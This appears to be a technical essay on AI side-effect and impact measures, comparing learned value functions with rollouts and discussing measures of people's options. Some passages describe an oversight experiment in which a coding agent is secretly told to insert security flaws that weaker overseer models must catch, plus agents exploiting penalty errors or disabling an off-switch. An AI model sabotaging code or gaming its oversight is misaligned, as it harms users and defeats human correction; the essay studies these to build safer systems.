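| Behaviour of others | A caretaker who used to free wedged boxes has left | The old value |

Suppose that during training the caretaker freed a wedged box after 20 steps, and the robot could then get it to the window in five more. At γ = 0.996, that goal is worth 0.905 with the box wedged and 0.980 with it free, so the correct penalty for wedging the box is 0.075. Once the caretaker leaves, the goal is worth 0 with the box wedged, and the penalty should be 0.980, 13 times as much. But the room looks the same, so a frozen network still gives a penalty of 0.075.

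More training before the change would not have helped, because the network's input contains only the current state and the action. The true value also depends on the probability of each next state, which has changed. *Adapting to Changes in Agent Behavior via Finite-Depth Policy Sensitivity* (2026) formalises this by giving the other agent a behaviour parameter. Each setting of the parameter creates a different environment for the learner, although the physical dynamics and the reward stay the same.

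A designer can give the network information that reveals the change, such as a reading of the floor's friction or a record of when the caretaker last came. A network trained with many different caretakers could then give the right value. But if the new reading lies outside the training distribution, the network has to extrapolate again.

The robot may even cause the change. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that people and institutions adapt to an AI system once it is in use, so the environment comes to depend on the system's policy. For example, the caretaker might stop checking the room because a robot now works there, and data collected before the robot arrived can't include that response.

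A method's success under one kind of change is also poor evidence that it will succeed under another. No method did best under every kind of change in the benchmarks and gridworld experiments that Wibowo and colleagues compare. They leave open the question of how to identify the unknown cause of a change from the agent's observations.

### Who collected the data

An estimate of what can be undone also depends on whose actions the data records. In *Learning the Arrow of Time*, Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019) trained a network to give each state a number, h, that tends to rise as time passes. If breaking vases is common in the data and mending them is rare, states with more broken vases get a higher h. The agent then receives a penalty for any step that raises h.

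The method needs no reward and no list of things to protect. Rahaman and colleagues trained it on 4,096 random walks through a small grid with vases. The number h jumped by about the same amount whenever the agent broke a vase, and stayed level when the agent only moved. In Sokoban, h rose sharply when a box came to rest against a wall. An agent with the penalty broke fewer vases but also reached its goal less often, perhaps partly because it could not reach some goals without breaking a vase.

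Rahaman and colleagues point out that data from a practitioner of kintsugi, the Japanese art of repairing broken pottery, could reverse the result. For one simple version of the method, they derive

$$h = \frac{p_N - p_0}{c}$$

where p₀ gives the probability of each state at the start of the recordings, p_N gives it after N steps, and c is a constant that keeps h small.

The penalty for breaking a vase depends on the recordings, even if the vase is equally fragile in all of them. Suppose c = 1 and the vase is broken at the start of half the recordings. If a clumsy agent leaves it broken at the end of 90% of them, h is 0.4 for the broken vase and −0.4 for the intact one, so breaking it raises h by 0.8. If a repairer leaves it broken in only 10%, the signs swap, and mending the vase incurs a penalty. If the vase is instead broken in 90% of recordings at both the start and the end, h is zero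 for both states, and breaking it incurs no penalty.

Rahaman and colleagues chose random actions because a random agent is unlikely to repair broken pottery, but random actions explore complex environments poorly. The network can also learn the wrong signal. When the researchers added a clock to the input, the network's output, h, partly tracked the clock, so every step looked slightly irreversible.

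Relative reachability is less exposed to this problem in theory, because it depends on what the best policy could reach, whatever the agent in the data did. But a learned estimate can draw only on recorded transitions. If the data came from someone who can repair vases, a broken vase would look recoverable, which is true only while someone with that skill is available.

### Training an agent against a fixed penalty

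A penalty that is fairly accurate on average can still fail once an agent trains against it. Training favors actions with a high reward and a low estimated penalty, and an estimate can be low either because the action is harmless or because the network underestimates the penalty.

Suppose there are 100 equally rewarding plans for a task, each with a true penalty of 1, and the estimates of those penalties have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. The lowest estimate will be about 0.5 on average. An agent that picks the plan with that estimate will appear to have halved its impact, but the true penalty is still 1.

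AUP's penalty is an absolute difference, so it can't fall below zero. The network can therefore underestimate the penalty only for actions with a real impact. If the network fails to represent some damage, its Q-values for acting and for doing nothing are the same, so the penalty is zero. In the robot datasets from 2025, searching for the highest-valued action led to the edge of the possible range, where the estimates had the least support. Searching for the lowest penalty may also lead to actions whose estimates have little support.

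In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues trained the agent against a frozen auxiliary network, so the agent could have learned to exploit the network's errors. The penalty still reduced side effects, even when every episode used a new level, so any exploitation didn't cancel the benefit. But the agent was small and had only a few kinds of action, and the researchers didn't measure the errors in the penalty, so the result doesn't show how a more capable agent would behave.

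### Ensembles and pessimism

The standard remedy for overestimation is pessimism, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes as subtracting Γ(s, a) from each estimated value, with a large Γ where data are scarce. The agent then prefers actions that have high estimated values and are well covered by the data. The theoretical guarantee requires data on the states and actions that the optimal policy would visit. An impact measure with many auxiliary goals would need such data for each goal's optimal policy.

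A low value isn't always the cautious choice in an impact score. Suppose that disabling an off-switch raises an auxiliary value from 0.2 to 0.7, so the correct penalty is 0.5. If the data on disabling it are so scarce that Γ is also 0.5, the pessimistic value is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, and the penalty falls to zero.

A designer could instead be pessimistic about the penalty itself, for example by training several networks from different random starting points (an ensemble), calculating the penalty with each, and applying the highest result. This should make gaps in the data harder to exploit, because the agent would have to find an action whose penalty every network underestimates. But the agent would also avoid harmless but unusual actions.

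Controlling overestimation with ensembles alone can require up to 500 networks, according to *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*. The paper's method needs only four to ten because it also lowers value estimates outside the data.

Too much pessimism also causes problems. *RankQ* (2026) notes that conservative Q-learning, a popular method, has no limit on how far it lowers the values of unfamiliar actions, so long training can make them much too low. An impact score based on these values could then wrongly indicate a large loss of options.

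Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026) argue in *Generalization in offline RL* that the pattern of pessimism matters more than its amount. They trained a simulated arm in four positions, 90 degrees apart, and tested it at other angles. When the pessimism was applied equally to all four positions, the arm performed almost perfectly even with values too low by ten times the highest possible return. Uneven pessimism never produced better results, and larger amounts of it made the arm perform worse. In offline learning, the pattern of pessimism comes from the data. A robot that had mostly handled boxes on the left side of a room might therefore face larger penalties on the right side for no good reason.

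None of this helps with the caretaker. Every network in an ensemble would have learned from data in which he freed the boxes, so they would all output the same penalty, 0.075.

### Continued training

The network could keep learning after deployment, which is the most direct way to handle changed dynamics and changed behaviour, as long as the agent observes the consequences. For instance, *JEPA-TTT* (2026) updates a learned world model after the world's dynamics change, using new observations but no reward.

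The designer also has to decide whether to keep old data. *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that outdated experience can slow adaptation when the environment changes. It is better to discard this data if the change is permanent and to keep it if the old conditions will return.

New experience corrects some errors in an impact penalty more readily than others. If the penalty for a harmless action is too high, the agent avoids the action and never collects the data that would lower the penalty. The network can correct a penalty that is too low, but only after the agent has taken the harmful action and caused damage. Learning this way may be acceptable when the agent breaks a vase, but not when it destroys something irreplaceable. Similarly, the robot would not learn that the caretaker had left until a box had stayed wedged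 for longer than usual.

### Adjusting the penalty's weight

Overman and Bayati adjust how much the estimates count without changing the estimates themselves. In their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, an agent proposes several actions, including a cautious baseline, and gives each one a utility U. A group of overseers also scores each action. The penalty Δ for an action adds up how far each overseer's score for it is from their score for the baseline, as AUP does with Q-values.

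At each step t, the method does the following:

1. It chooses the action with the highest U − λₜΔ.
2. It observes a loss ℓₜ between 0 and 1, which measures how harmful the action was.
3. It sets λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α), where α is the target for the average loss and η is the step size.

Harm above the target makes the next choice more cautious, and harm below it makes the next choice bolder. Let λ̄ be a weight at which the penalty outweighs any gain in utility, so that the agent always picks the baseline. The baseline causes no loss, so λ can't climb more than one step above λ̄. Adding up all the changes in λ then gives the guarantee:

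$$\text{average loss} \le \alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{t+1}$$

With λ̄ = 1, λ₀ = 0 and η = 0.1, the extra term is 0.11 after 100 decisions and 0.011 after 1,000.

The guarantee holds for any sequence of situations, even one an adversary has chosen, so it covers new states, changed dynamics and changed behaviour with no need to distinguish between them. But it assumes that the baseline is always safe, that every other action has a penalty above zero, and that someone observes the exact loss after each step.

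Gaps in the overseers' knowledge remain a problem. If the overseers score a harmful action exactly like the baseline, its penalty is zero and no weight can rule it out. If the two scores differ only slightly, the weight has to become very large. For example, if the largest utility advantage is 1 and the smallest penalty for a harmful action is 0.01, the weight may have to reach 100. At η = 0.1, the bound then gives no guarantee for the first thousand decisions.

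### The experiments

Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software issues. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three patches for each issue at different effort levels, and the lowest-effort patch was the baseline. When writing the highest-effort patch, the agent had a 50% chance of being secretly told to add a security flaw. Ten overseers, all running the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, each saw the patch and four random files.

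Without oversight, the system chose a flawed patch for 55% of issues. Oversight with a 5% target cut this to 5.0%, but it also lowered the share of issues solved from 29.0% to 14.3%, only slightly above the 12.0% solved by always choosing the baseline.

Another test raised the chance of a secret instruction from 20% to 80% after 100 issues and lowered it again after 200. With the same 5% target, the rates of flawed patches in the three stages were 6.7%, 6.1% and 3.8%. A voting system with an adjustable threshold reached 18.2% in the middle stage. This is good evidence that the method adapts quickly when it receives every loss immediately. The test doesn't show how the method performs under optimisation pressure, because the agent never trained against the overseers.

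The closest comparison with AUP used exact Q-values as the scores in a gridworld where the agent had to avoid eight species that were common in summer and rare in winter. When both methods caused harm on about 22.5% of steps, the adaptive method earned a reward of 70, compared with 62 for AUP with a fixed λ. In sample runs of 70 steps, the adaptive method did less harm than AUP in summer (61 against 88) but more in winter (55 against 19). Overman and Bayati consider the extra winter harm a sensible trade for more exploration. It also shows that the method uses α as a budget and acts less cautiously when losses are low.

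### Losses that appear years later

The guarantee allows for delay. If every loss becomes known within D steps, the extra term grows by D/(t + 1), which approaches zero as t increases. If effects take ten years to appear, an agent that makes one decision a day has a D of 3,650, and the delay's contribution falls to 0.05 only after 73,000 days, or 200 years. Making decisions more often doesn't shorten the wait, because D grows in proportion and reaching 0.05 always takes 20 times the delay.

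If all the losses take ten years to appear, λ doesn't change during that time, so the agent makes 3,650 decisions with whatever weight the designer chose at the start.

A designer could avoid the wait by asking a judge to estimate the long-term harm immediately. Random errors in those estimates average out, but a consistent error can remain in the bound permanently. A judge who always misses slow harms would report a loss of zero, and the method would then lower the penalty. To catch them, the judge would have to predict effects years ahead, which is the problem the learned values were meant to solve. Overman and Bayati also caution that controlling an average rate is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes, since a target of 5% permits one irreversible disaster in 20 decisions.

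## When are rollouts more accurate than a learned value function?

Rollouts are more accurate when the simulator behaves like the real world and the agent can run it often enough to average out chance. In recent tests on mathematics problems, where researchers can restart a language model from any point in its work, a few simulated continuations gave better estimates than a trained value network. In the board game Go, however, a value network came close to the accuracy of the best rollouts while using 15,000 times less computation.

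Impact measures are a harder case than either, because they need optimal values for many goals over a long future.

### What a ten-year rollout costs

Suppose an agent makes one decision a day, chooses among five actions and looks ten years ahead. If it runs 32 rollouts of 3,650 steps for each action, it simulates 5 × 32 × 3,650 = 584,000 steps per decision. Each auxiliary goal has its own best policy, so it needs its own rollouts. With 30 goals, as in the AUP gridworlds, the agent simulates about 17.5 million steps per decision. A universal value function approximator would need 150 evaluations, one for each pair of an action and a goal.

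Most of the computation for the network goes into training, which the designer does once and can use for every later decision. Rollouts also involve training, because a policy has to choose the agent's next action at each simulated step, and the agent usually has to learn a good policy for every goal.

Rollouts also have random error. Suppose each one ends in success, worth 1, or failure, worth 0, and the true chance of success is p. The average of K rollouts then has a standard error of

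$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{K}}$$

With p = 1/2 and K = 32, the standard error of the average is 0.088. An impact penalty compares two such averages, and the standard error of their difference is 0.125. Detecting a loss of 0.01 requires reducing that to about 0.005, which would take 20,000 rollouts per action.

This noise makes AUP's penalty too large on average, even when the value estimates are unbiased. The penalty is an absolute difference, so errors in either direction increase it. With 32 rollouts per action, an action that changes nothing would receive an average penalty of about 0.10. A designer can reduce the noise by using the same random events in both simulations, but this helps less as the two futures diverge.

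A trained network returns the same value every time for the same input, so it has no sampling noise. This also makes its errors harder to notice, because repeating the query doesn't reveal or reduce them.

| | Rollouts | Learned value function |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of each decision | 584,000 steps per goal in the example | five evaluations per goal |
| Cost beforehand | a simulator and a policy for each goal | training on a large amount of experience |
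| Random error | shrinks with the square root of the number of rollouts | fixed once training ends |
| Systematic error | weak policies and a wrong simulator | bootstrapped errors and gaps in the data |
| After the world changes | correct once someone updates the simulator | wrong until the network learns from new data |

### What a rollout takes for granted

A rollout shows what one policy achieves, while an impact measure asks what the best policy could achieve. The average result of many rollouts is therefore only a lower bound on the optimal value:

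$$V^\pi(s) \le V^*(s)$$

In the box room, the goal of getting the box under the window was worth 0.590 after a no-op and 0 after a push into the corner. If the robot's policy for this goal succeeds in only half the rollouts, the rollouts give values of 0.295 and 0, so the penalty for the push is half what it should be.

The error can also go the other way. If a harmless push leaves the box in a position that the policy handles badly, the rollouts will show a loss that a better policy would avoid. This can happen because lower bounds on two values don't bound the difference between them.

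A rollout is also affected by every error in its simulator. If the simulator makes an important mistake in one step out of a thousand, a 30-step rollout has a 97% chance of avoiding any mistake, but a 3,650-step rollout has less than a 3% chance. Running more rollouts with the same simulator doesn't remove these errors.

The same is true of errors about other people. In the earlier example, a caretaker used to free wedged boxes and then left. A rollout that still includes him gives the same outdated penalty, 0.075, as a frozen value network. But the designer can remove him from the simulator and the next rollout will give the correct penalty, while a network would need new training data from a room without him.

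### Go

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) directly compares rollouts with a learned value function in AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional Go player without a handicap. A typical Go position allows about 250 moves and a game lasts about 150 turns, so no program can examine every continuation. AlphaGo's value network instead predicted the winner from the current position.

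"Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search" took positions from games between human experts and compared how accurately AlphaGo's value network and the average of 100 rollouts predicted the games' results. A single pass through the network was consistently more accurate than rollouts that used a fast, weak policy. It came close to the accuracy of rollouts that used AlphaGo's strongest policy, with 15,000 times less computation. One would expect that factor, since 100 rollouts of 150 moves each require 15,000 evaluations of the policy.

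The fast policy took 2 microseconds to choose a move and predicted the expert's move 24% of the time. A full policy network took 3 milliseconds and was right 57% of the time. A 150-move rollout therefore takes 0.3 milliseconds with the fast policy and almost half a second with the network. AlphaGo could run about 1,500 rollouts with the weaker fast policy in the time that one would take with the network.

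The program that Silver and colleagues settled on searched several moves ahead and, at the end of each line, averaged the network's prediction with the result of one fast rollout. It won at least 95% of its games against versions with other combinations of components, including those that evaluated positions with the network alone or rollouts alone. Silver and colleagues suggest that the two methods complement each other because the network approximates the outcome of strong play, while a rollout gives the exact outcome of weaker play. But AlphaGo Zero, a stronger program from 2017, dropped the rollouts and relied on its network.

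The network's accuracy depended on how many separate games it learned from. When the researchers trained it on every position from a set of complete games, its average squared error was 0.19 on those games and 0.37 on new ones. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share the same result, so the network had memorised results instead of learning to judge positions. The researchers then trained it on 30 million positions, each from a different game, and the error was 0.226 on those positions and 0.234 on new ones.

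### Steps in a mathematical argument

Language models offer a cleaner test. A model writes out a solution step by step and receives a reward only if the final answer is correct. The value of an unfinished solution is the probability that the model will finish it correctly. Since the state is just the text so far, researchers can feed it back in and sample as many endings as they like.

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) tested the value network in PPO, the algorithm used in the SafeLife experiments and a standard way to train language models. They sampled 256 endings from each intermediate step and treated the average result as the true value. The network's estimate was within 0.05 of that value no more than 65% of the time. The average of a few sampled endings (nine by default) was that close 70–90% of the time.

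The network did even worse at comparing options. Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled five possible next steps from the same point and tested whether the network could pick the one with the highest true value. For most of training, it did little better than chance (20%). Yet its predictions explained 70–90% of the variance in outcomes, a good result on the usual test of a value network. It could apparently tell how hard a problem was without being able to tell which steps were good. An impact penalty depends on comparing actions in the same state, and a good overall accuracy score would be little evidence that a network can do this.

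Nine samples are enough here partly because most steps are almost certain to lead to a correct answer or almost certain not to. When the true chance is one half, the closest averages that nine results can give are 4/9 and 5/9, which both miss by more than 0.05, so the rollouts' high accuracy must come mostly from the steps with a nearly certain outcome.

The network's estimates also became less accurate towards the end of a solution, perhaps because the later steps vary more and look less like its training data. The rollout estimates became more accurate, because chance has less effect on the outcome of a nearly finished solution.

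Kazemnejad and colleagues then trained language models with the sampled values instead of the network's. Each round of training took up to twice as long for a model with 7 billion parameters and up to five times as long for one with 1.1 billion. The larger model still reached ordinary PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of the time PPO took, and the smaller model did so in about one third.

These tests favour rollouts in one important respect, because they define the true value by the language model's own behaviour, which rollouts sample directly. The lower-bound problem therefore doesn't arise. It would arise for an optimal value, which depends on the best solution any policy could write.

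### Which way the value moved

A value network can do worse than chance at judging whether a step helped. *TPPO* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) compared the changes a PPO value network predicted between points in a solution with the changes in sampled success rates. The network got the direction right 50.3% of the time at the start of training and 45.9% by the end. In one attempt, the model wrongly stated that an equation had only one solution, and the network predicted a small rise in its chance of success when that chance had dropped by 0.99.

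Wang and colleagues designed a network that tracks these changes explicitly. They show that each new word, or part of a word, multiplies the odds of success by how likely it is in solutions that will succeed, divided by how likely it is in solutions that will fail. If the chance of success is 50% and the next word is three times as likely in successful solutions as in failing ones, the odds go from 1:1 to 3:1 and the chance becomes 75%. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the network outputs one number per word, keeps a running total and converts that total into a probability.

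To isolate the effect of this design, the researchers trained different value networks on the output of the same language model. The standard network got the direction of change right 50.7% of the time and the new one 52.7%. For changes larger than the sampling noise, the figures were 51.1% and 53.9%.

The improvement is tiny, and a penalty with that accuracy could barely distinguish harmful steps from helpful ones. But it seems to have been enough for training, since language models trained with the new network scored 7.0 and 8.4 percentage points higher on mathematics tests than those trained with ordinary PPO. A learning algorithm can use a very weak signal because it averages over an enormous number of steps, whereas an impact measure has to be right about each particular action.

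### How many continuations are enough

In *FORKGRPO*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly sampled values become reliable as the number of samples grows. They drew 32 continuations from each intermediate point they tested in school mathematics problems, used the averages as a reference, and repeated the calculation with smaller samples. In the table, sign agreement is how often the smaller sample matched the reference on whether a stretch of reasoning had raised or lowered the value.

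| | 2 continuations | 4 continuations | 8 continuations | 16 continuations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign agreement | 74.4% | 84.1% | 92.3% | 94.8% |
| Average error in value | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

A correct answer was worth 1 and a wrong one −1, so an error of 0.07 is 3.5% of the full range. Increasing the number of continuations from two to eight reduced the error a lot, but increasing it to 16 made little further difference. The smaller samples were subsets of the same 32 continuations, so the agreement looks better than it would with fresh samples.

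The number of continuations needed also depends on the size of the effect. Jia and colleagues prove that the average squared error in the difference between two sampled values falls at least as fast as one over the number of continuations. An effect a tenth as large therefore needs about a hundred times as many continuations for the same reliability. Eight continuations may be plenty to detect a wrong step in a proof but far too few to detect a slight loss of options.

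### Showing the network some rollouts

Researchers can also give the rollouts to the value network as input. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (Manvi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) trains a network that reads up to 32 other attempts at the same problem, along with their results, before it judges an unfinished solution. The other attempts add information about which answers are correct and where this language model tends to go wrong.

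The researchers tested the network at nine points in each of 16 solutions, using eight fresh continuations from each point as the reference. Giving the network access to other attempts reduced its average error from 0.17 to 0.08 in the first third of a solution, from 0.29 to 0.12 in the middle third and from 0.05 to 0.02 in the last third. Some of the remaining error may come from the reference, because eight continuations give a noisy estimate.

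Each doubling of the number of attempts shown to the network reduced its prediction loss by only about 10%. Giving the network the correct answer helped less than showing it other attempts, presumably because the answer contains no information about how the language model behaves.

The network's input must not include the ending of the solution it is evaluating. When Manvi and colleagues included that ending and its reward, the network copied the result, reached zero training error and gave no useful information about individual steps.

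This approach takes less compute than sampling new endings at every step, because it reuses one set of attempts for every point in a solution. An impact measure could similarly simulate a few dozen futures from the current state and feed them to a network that evaluates all the available actions, though nobody appears to have tried this yet.

### Pricing an option

An older case comes from finance, where a fitted value replaces a simulation that would be too large to run. An American option is the right to buy or sell something, such as a share, at a fixed price on any date until the option expires. On each date, the holder compares the payoff from using the option now with the continuation value, which is the expected payoff from keeping it. The continuation value is an optimal value because it assumes the holder will make the best choice on every later date.

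A direct simulation has to branch at every date. To value keeping the option today, it has to simulate several prices for tomorrow, then several prices for the next day from each of those. With ten branches per date and 50 dates, there are 10⁵⁰ paths.

Longstaff and Schwartz (2001), in *Valuing American Options by Simulation*, avoid the branching by using least-squares regression, which fits a curve to data:

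1. Simulate many separate price paths, say 100,000, and record each path's payoff at expiry.
2. Go back one date. Fit a curve that predicts each path's recorded payoff from its price on this date. This curve estimates the continuation value.
3. Wherever using the option now pays more than the curve predicts, replace the recorded payoff with the payoff from using it now.
4. Repeat until the first date, then average the recorded payoffs, discounted to the present.

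With 50 dates, this takes 5 million simulated steps. *Leave-One-Out Least Square Monte Carlo Algorithm for Pricing American Options* (Woo, Liu and Choi, 2018) explains that the amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of paths and dates.

The fitted curve determines when the holder uses the option, but the recorded payoffs always come from the simulated paths. A small error in the curve therefore matters only if it changes a decision. An alternative version records the curve's prediction whenever the holder keeps the option, much as bootstrapping does. Woo and colleagues cite three earlier studies that found a significantly larger bias in that version.

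Longstaff and Schwartz's method still has two opposing biases. One makes the estimated price too low, because a simple curve can't match the true continuation value exactly and so the simulated holder sometimes acts at the wrong time. Rollouts of any imperfect policy give a lower bound on the optimal value for the same reason.

The estimate can also be too high, because the same paths are used to fit the curve and to measure the payoff. The curve partly fits the random variation in each path, so the holder tends to keep the option on paths that happen to do well later. Woo and colleagues show that this look-ahead bias is roughly proportional to the number of terms in the curve divided by the number of paths. Pricing the option on a second, independent set of paths removes the bias but doubles the amount of simulation. Their method instead leaves each path out of the regression that decides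 what to do on it, which removes the bias with almost no extra computation.

For an option on a single share, the answers can be checked against a nearly exact value computed on a fine grid of prices and dates. *Finite-Difference Solution Ansatz approach in Least-Squares Monte Carlo* (Huo, 2023) compares fitted continuation values with such a solution. Grids become too large when an option depends on many prices, but other methods can then provide an upper bound. Woo and colleagues consider those methods too slow for daily use because they reintroduce nested simulation.

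Impact measures would benefit from both lower and upper bounds on value. Suppose a goal's value is between 0.55 and 0.62 after a no-op and between 0.30 and 0.40 after some action. Compared with the no-op, the action then lowers that value by at least 0.15 and at most 0.32. Lower bounds alone would leave the size of the loss almost unconstrained.

### A short rollout with a learned value at its end

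The agent can also simulate a few steps and use a learned value for the rest. With h simulated steps, the estimate is

$$\hat V_h(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{h-1} \gamma^k r_k + \gamma^h\, \hat V(s_h)\right]$$

where r_k is the reward after k steps and s_h is the state at the end of the rollout. AUP's inaction rollouts already work this way, and multi-step training targets apply the same formula to recorded experience.

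In the ten-year example, a 30-step rollout reduces the simulation from 584,000 steps per goal to 4,800. If the simulated agent acts the same way for every goal, for example by doing nothing, the same 4,800 steps can be reused for all 30 goals. The network then evaluates each of the 160 end states once per goal, for a total of 4,800 evaluations.

The short rollout removes the network's errors about the next 30 steps. If a vase is about to fall, for example, the network no longer has to predict the fall, because it evaluates a state in which the vase is already broken. Averaging over 32 end states also cancels some of the network's random errors.

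Most of the network's other errors remain after the rollout. The formula multiplies the error at the end state by γʰ, which for 30 steps is 0.89 at γ = 0.996 and 0.994 at the γ = 0.99981 needed for a ten-year effect. If the network's estimate doesn't reflect slow damage today, it probably won't reflect it 30 days later either. The result also includes the simulator's errors over those 30 steps, and the end state may be one that wasn't in the network's training data. The policy used in the rollout also affects the result, since a poor policy can waste opportunities that a better one would have kept.

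How long the rollout should be depends on how good the network is. Manvi and colleagues' PPO training results illustrate this. PPO has a setting, λ, that controls how much it relies on completed outcomes rather than learned values. (This λ is unrelated to the weight of an impact penalty.) The table shows accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition on which the untrained model scored 9.5%.

| What training relied on | Standard value network | Network shown other attempts |
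|---|---|---|
| Mostly completed outcomes (λ = 0.99) | 17.3% | 16.6% |
| Learned values at each step (λ = 0) | 11.5% | 29.3% |

Relying on completed outcomes worked better with the standard value network, but relying on learned values worked far better once the network was more accurate. These results come from one small language model, a value network that stayed fixed during training, and problems with right or wrong answers, so the size of the gain may differ in other settings.

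### Completed outcomes

All of these methods had a large supply of completed outcomes to learn from and check against. AlphaGo's value network learned from 30 million finished games. Wang and colleagues sampled about 5.9 million finished solutions to evaluate their networks, and an options trader can always simulate more paths to expiry. The outcomes were also unambiguous, since a game has a winner, an answer is right or wrong, and an option pays a definite amount.

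The simulator was also exact in Go and in the mathematics problems, because the rules of Go are fully known and a language model can generate its own continuations. Option pricing, by contrast, depends on assumptions about how real share prices behave, and a check against a price grid doesn't test those assumptions. If they are wrong, the regression and the grid can give the same wrong price.

Completed outcomes are scarce for an agent that affects a whole society over ten years, and nobody can reset the society to its starting point and rerun it 32 times.

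## Whose options do the estimates measure?

AUP and relative reachability measure what the agent itself could still achieve. They can therefore miss an action that takes options away from a person but leaves the agent as capable as before. To catch such actions, researchers have proposed several measures of people's options. These measures need a model of how people behave, and there is little evidence of how accurately an agent can learn the measures.

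### The locked door

Suppose a robot shares a four-room building with a woman named Anna. The robot can open every door by radio, but Anna has no key. The robot then locks the door of the room she is in.

The robot can still go everywhere in the same number of steps, because doors unlock as it approaches. Its Q-values for reaching a room or moving a box are the same as before, so the AUP penalty is zero, even though Anna can now reach only one room instead of four.

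Relative reachability also counts states in which Anna is in the kitchen, but these remain reachable because the robot could unlock the door and let her walk there. An auxiliary reward for Anna being in the kitchen fails for the same reason. Its optimal Q-value is calculated as if the robot would open the door to earn the reward, even if it never does.

AUP can also make the opposite error. If the robot depended on a single physical key and gave it to Anna, the robot's own value estimates would fall, and AUP would penalize the gift.

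Turner and colleagues had a reason to expect the agent's options to be a proxy for people's options. In *Conservative Agency*, they worry about a designer who specifies the wrong reward and corrects it later. The correction helps only if the agent can still optimise the right reward. In that setting people act through the agent, so the agent's options are also people's options. The same assumption underlies the 2022 game, in which the reward is announced after a delay.

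The agent's options and people's options should often change together outside that setting as well. Breaking a vase takes it away from the agent as well as from people. An agent that takes money or control from people usually becomes more capable itself, and AUP penalizes gains as well as losses. AUP doesn't penalize the robot for locking the door because the robot already had access to every room and gains nothing by shutting Anna in. Such cases seem more likely when an agent already has far more access than the people around it.

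### Other people's value functions

The most direct alternative is to use the value functions of the people affected. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, gave an agent a set of value functions that others might have, with a probability P(V) for each. When the agent finishes its task in state s′, it receives

$$r = \alpha_1 r_1 + \gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_V P(V)\, V(s')$$

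where r₁ is its ordinary reward. The two coefficients set how much it cares about itself and about others. With α₂ = 0 the agent is selfish, and with α₁ = 0 it ignores its own reward.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also replaced the average with the value of the worst-off person, or capped each value at its level in the starting state, so that harming someone reduces the agent's reward but helping them adds nothing extra. These choices can change the agent's decision. Suppose Ben starts with a value of 0.8 and Anna with 0.4, and the agent has two plans.

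| | Ben | Anna | Average | Worst-off | Average with cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 1.0 | 0.2 | **0.60** | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Plan B | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.55 | **0.40** | **0.55** |

The plain average favours plan A, which helps Ben at Anna's expense, while the other two rules favour plan B.

The experiments used a gridworld inspired by Minecraft, in which agents share tools and the only key to a factory. As the researchers increased the weight on others, the agent's behaviour shifted from selfish to selfless. But the method takes the other agents' value functions as given, and in its main version the others act only after the agent has finished. It also estimates what others would get if they kept behaving as they do now. If Anna never leaves her room, locking her in doesn't lower the estimate unless the designer includes value functions for goals she doesn't currently pursue.

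### Empowerment

Empowerment avoids listing goals altogether. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 as the greatest influence that someone's actions can have on a later state:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(a; s')$$

Here I is mutual information, which measures in bits how much the action reveals about the resulting state. If Anna has four actions and each takes her to a different room, her empowerment is 2 bits. If the door is locked and every action leaves her where she is, her empowerment is 0. It is also 0 if every action takes her to a random room, because she has many possible futures but no control over them.

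Empowerment is hard to compute because the maximum covers whole sequences of actions and because mutual information is difficult to estimate in complex environments or over long horizons (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025, *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*). An agent trying to increase empowerment must also repeat the calculation for every state it might reach.

Researchers therefore use proxies. Du and colleagues (2020) let a simulated person act at random and measured how widely the final states varied. Myers and colleagues (2024) trained a network to tell which future states follow from which actions. They used it to estimate effective empowerment, which is the influence someone has under a particular policy, rather than the most they could have. Effective empowerment is a lower bound on that maximum, just as on-policy value is a lower bound on optimal value.

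Helping one person can hurt another. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) trained an assistant to maximise one simulated user's empowerment and found that, even in a very simple setting, the assistant can disempower a bystander who was not part of the objective. A measure of an agent's impact on society therefore has to combine the options of many people.

### Power in bits

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposed a measure that does this. The formulas below come from its August 2026 revision, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), which derives most of their form from a list of requirements. One requirement is that adding an unreachable goal should not change anyone's power.

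The starting point is how well a person h can attain a goal g, where a goal is any set of states that the person might want. This capability, C, is 1 once the goal is attained and 0 if the world ends without it. Otherwise it follows a recursion:

$$C_h^g(s) = \gamma_h\, \mathbb{E}\left[C_h^g(s')\right]$$

C is a value function whose expectation uses the robot's actual policy and a model of how the person would act when pursuing the goal, including mistakes. It doesn't assume that either behaves optimally. If the robot isn't going to unlock the door, Anna's capability to reach the kitchen is 0. Using the robot's actual policy also avoids AUP's problem with harms that the robot could prevent but doesn't.

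The person's power combines these capabilities over all possible goals:

$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C_h^g(s)^{\zeta}$$

Someone who is certain to achieve whichever of k goals they choose has log₂ k bits. The exponent ζ is greater than 1 so that reliable options count for more. Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2, which makes two certain goals worth 1 bit and four goals with a 50% chance each worth 0 bits.

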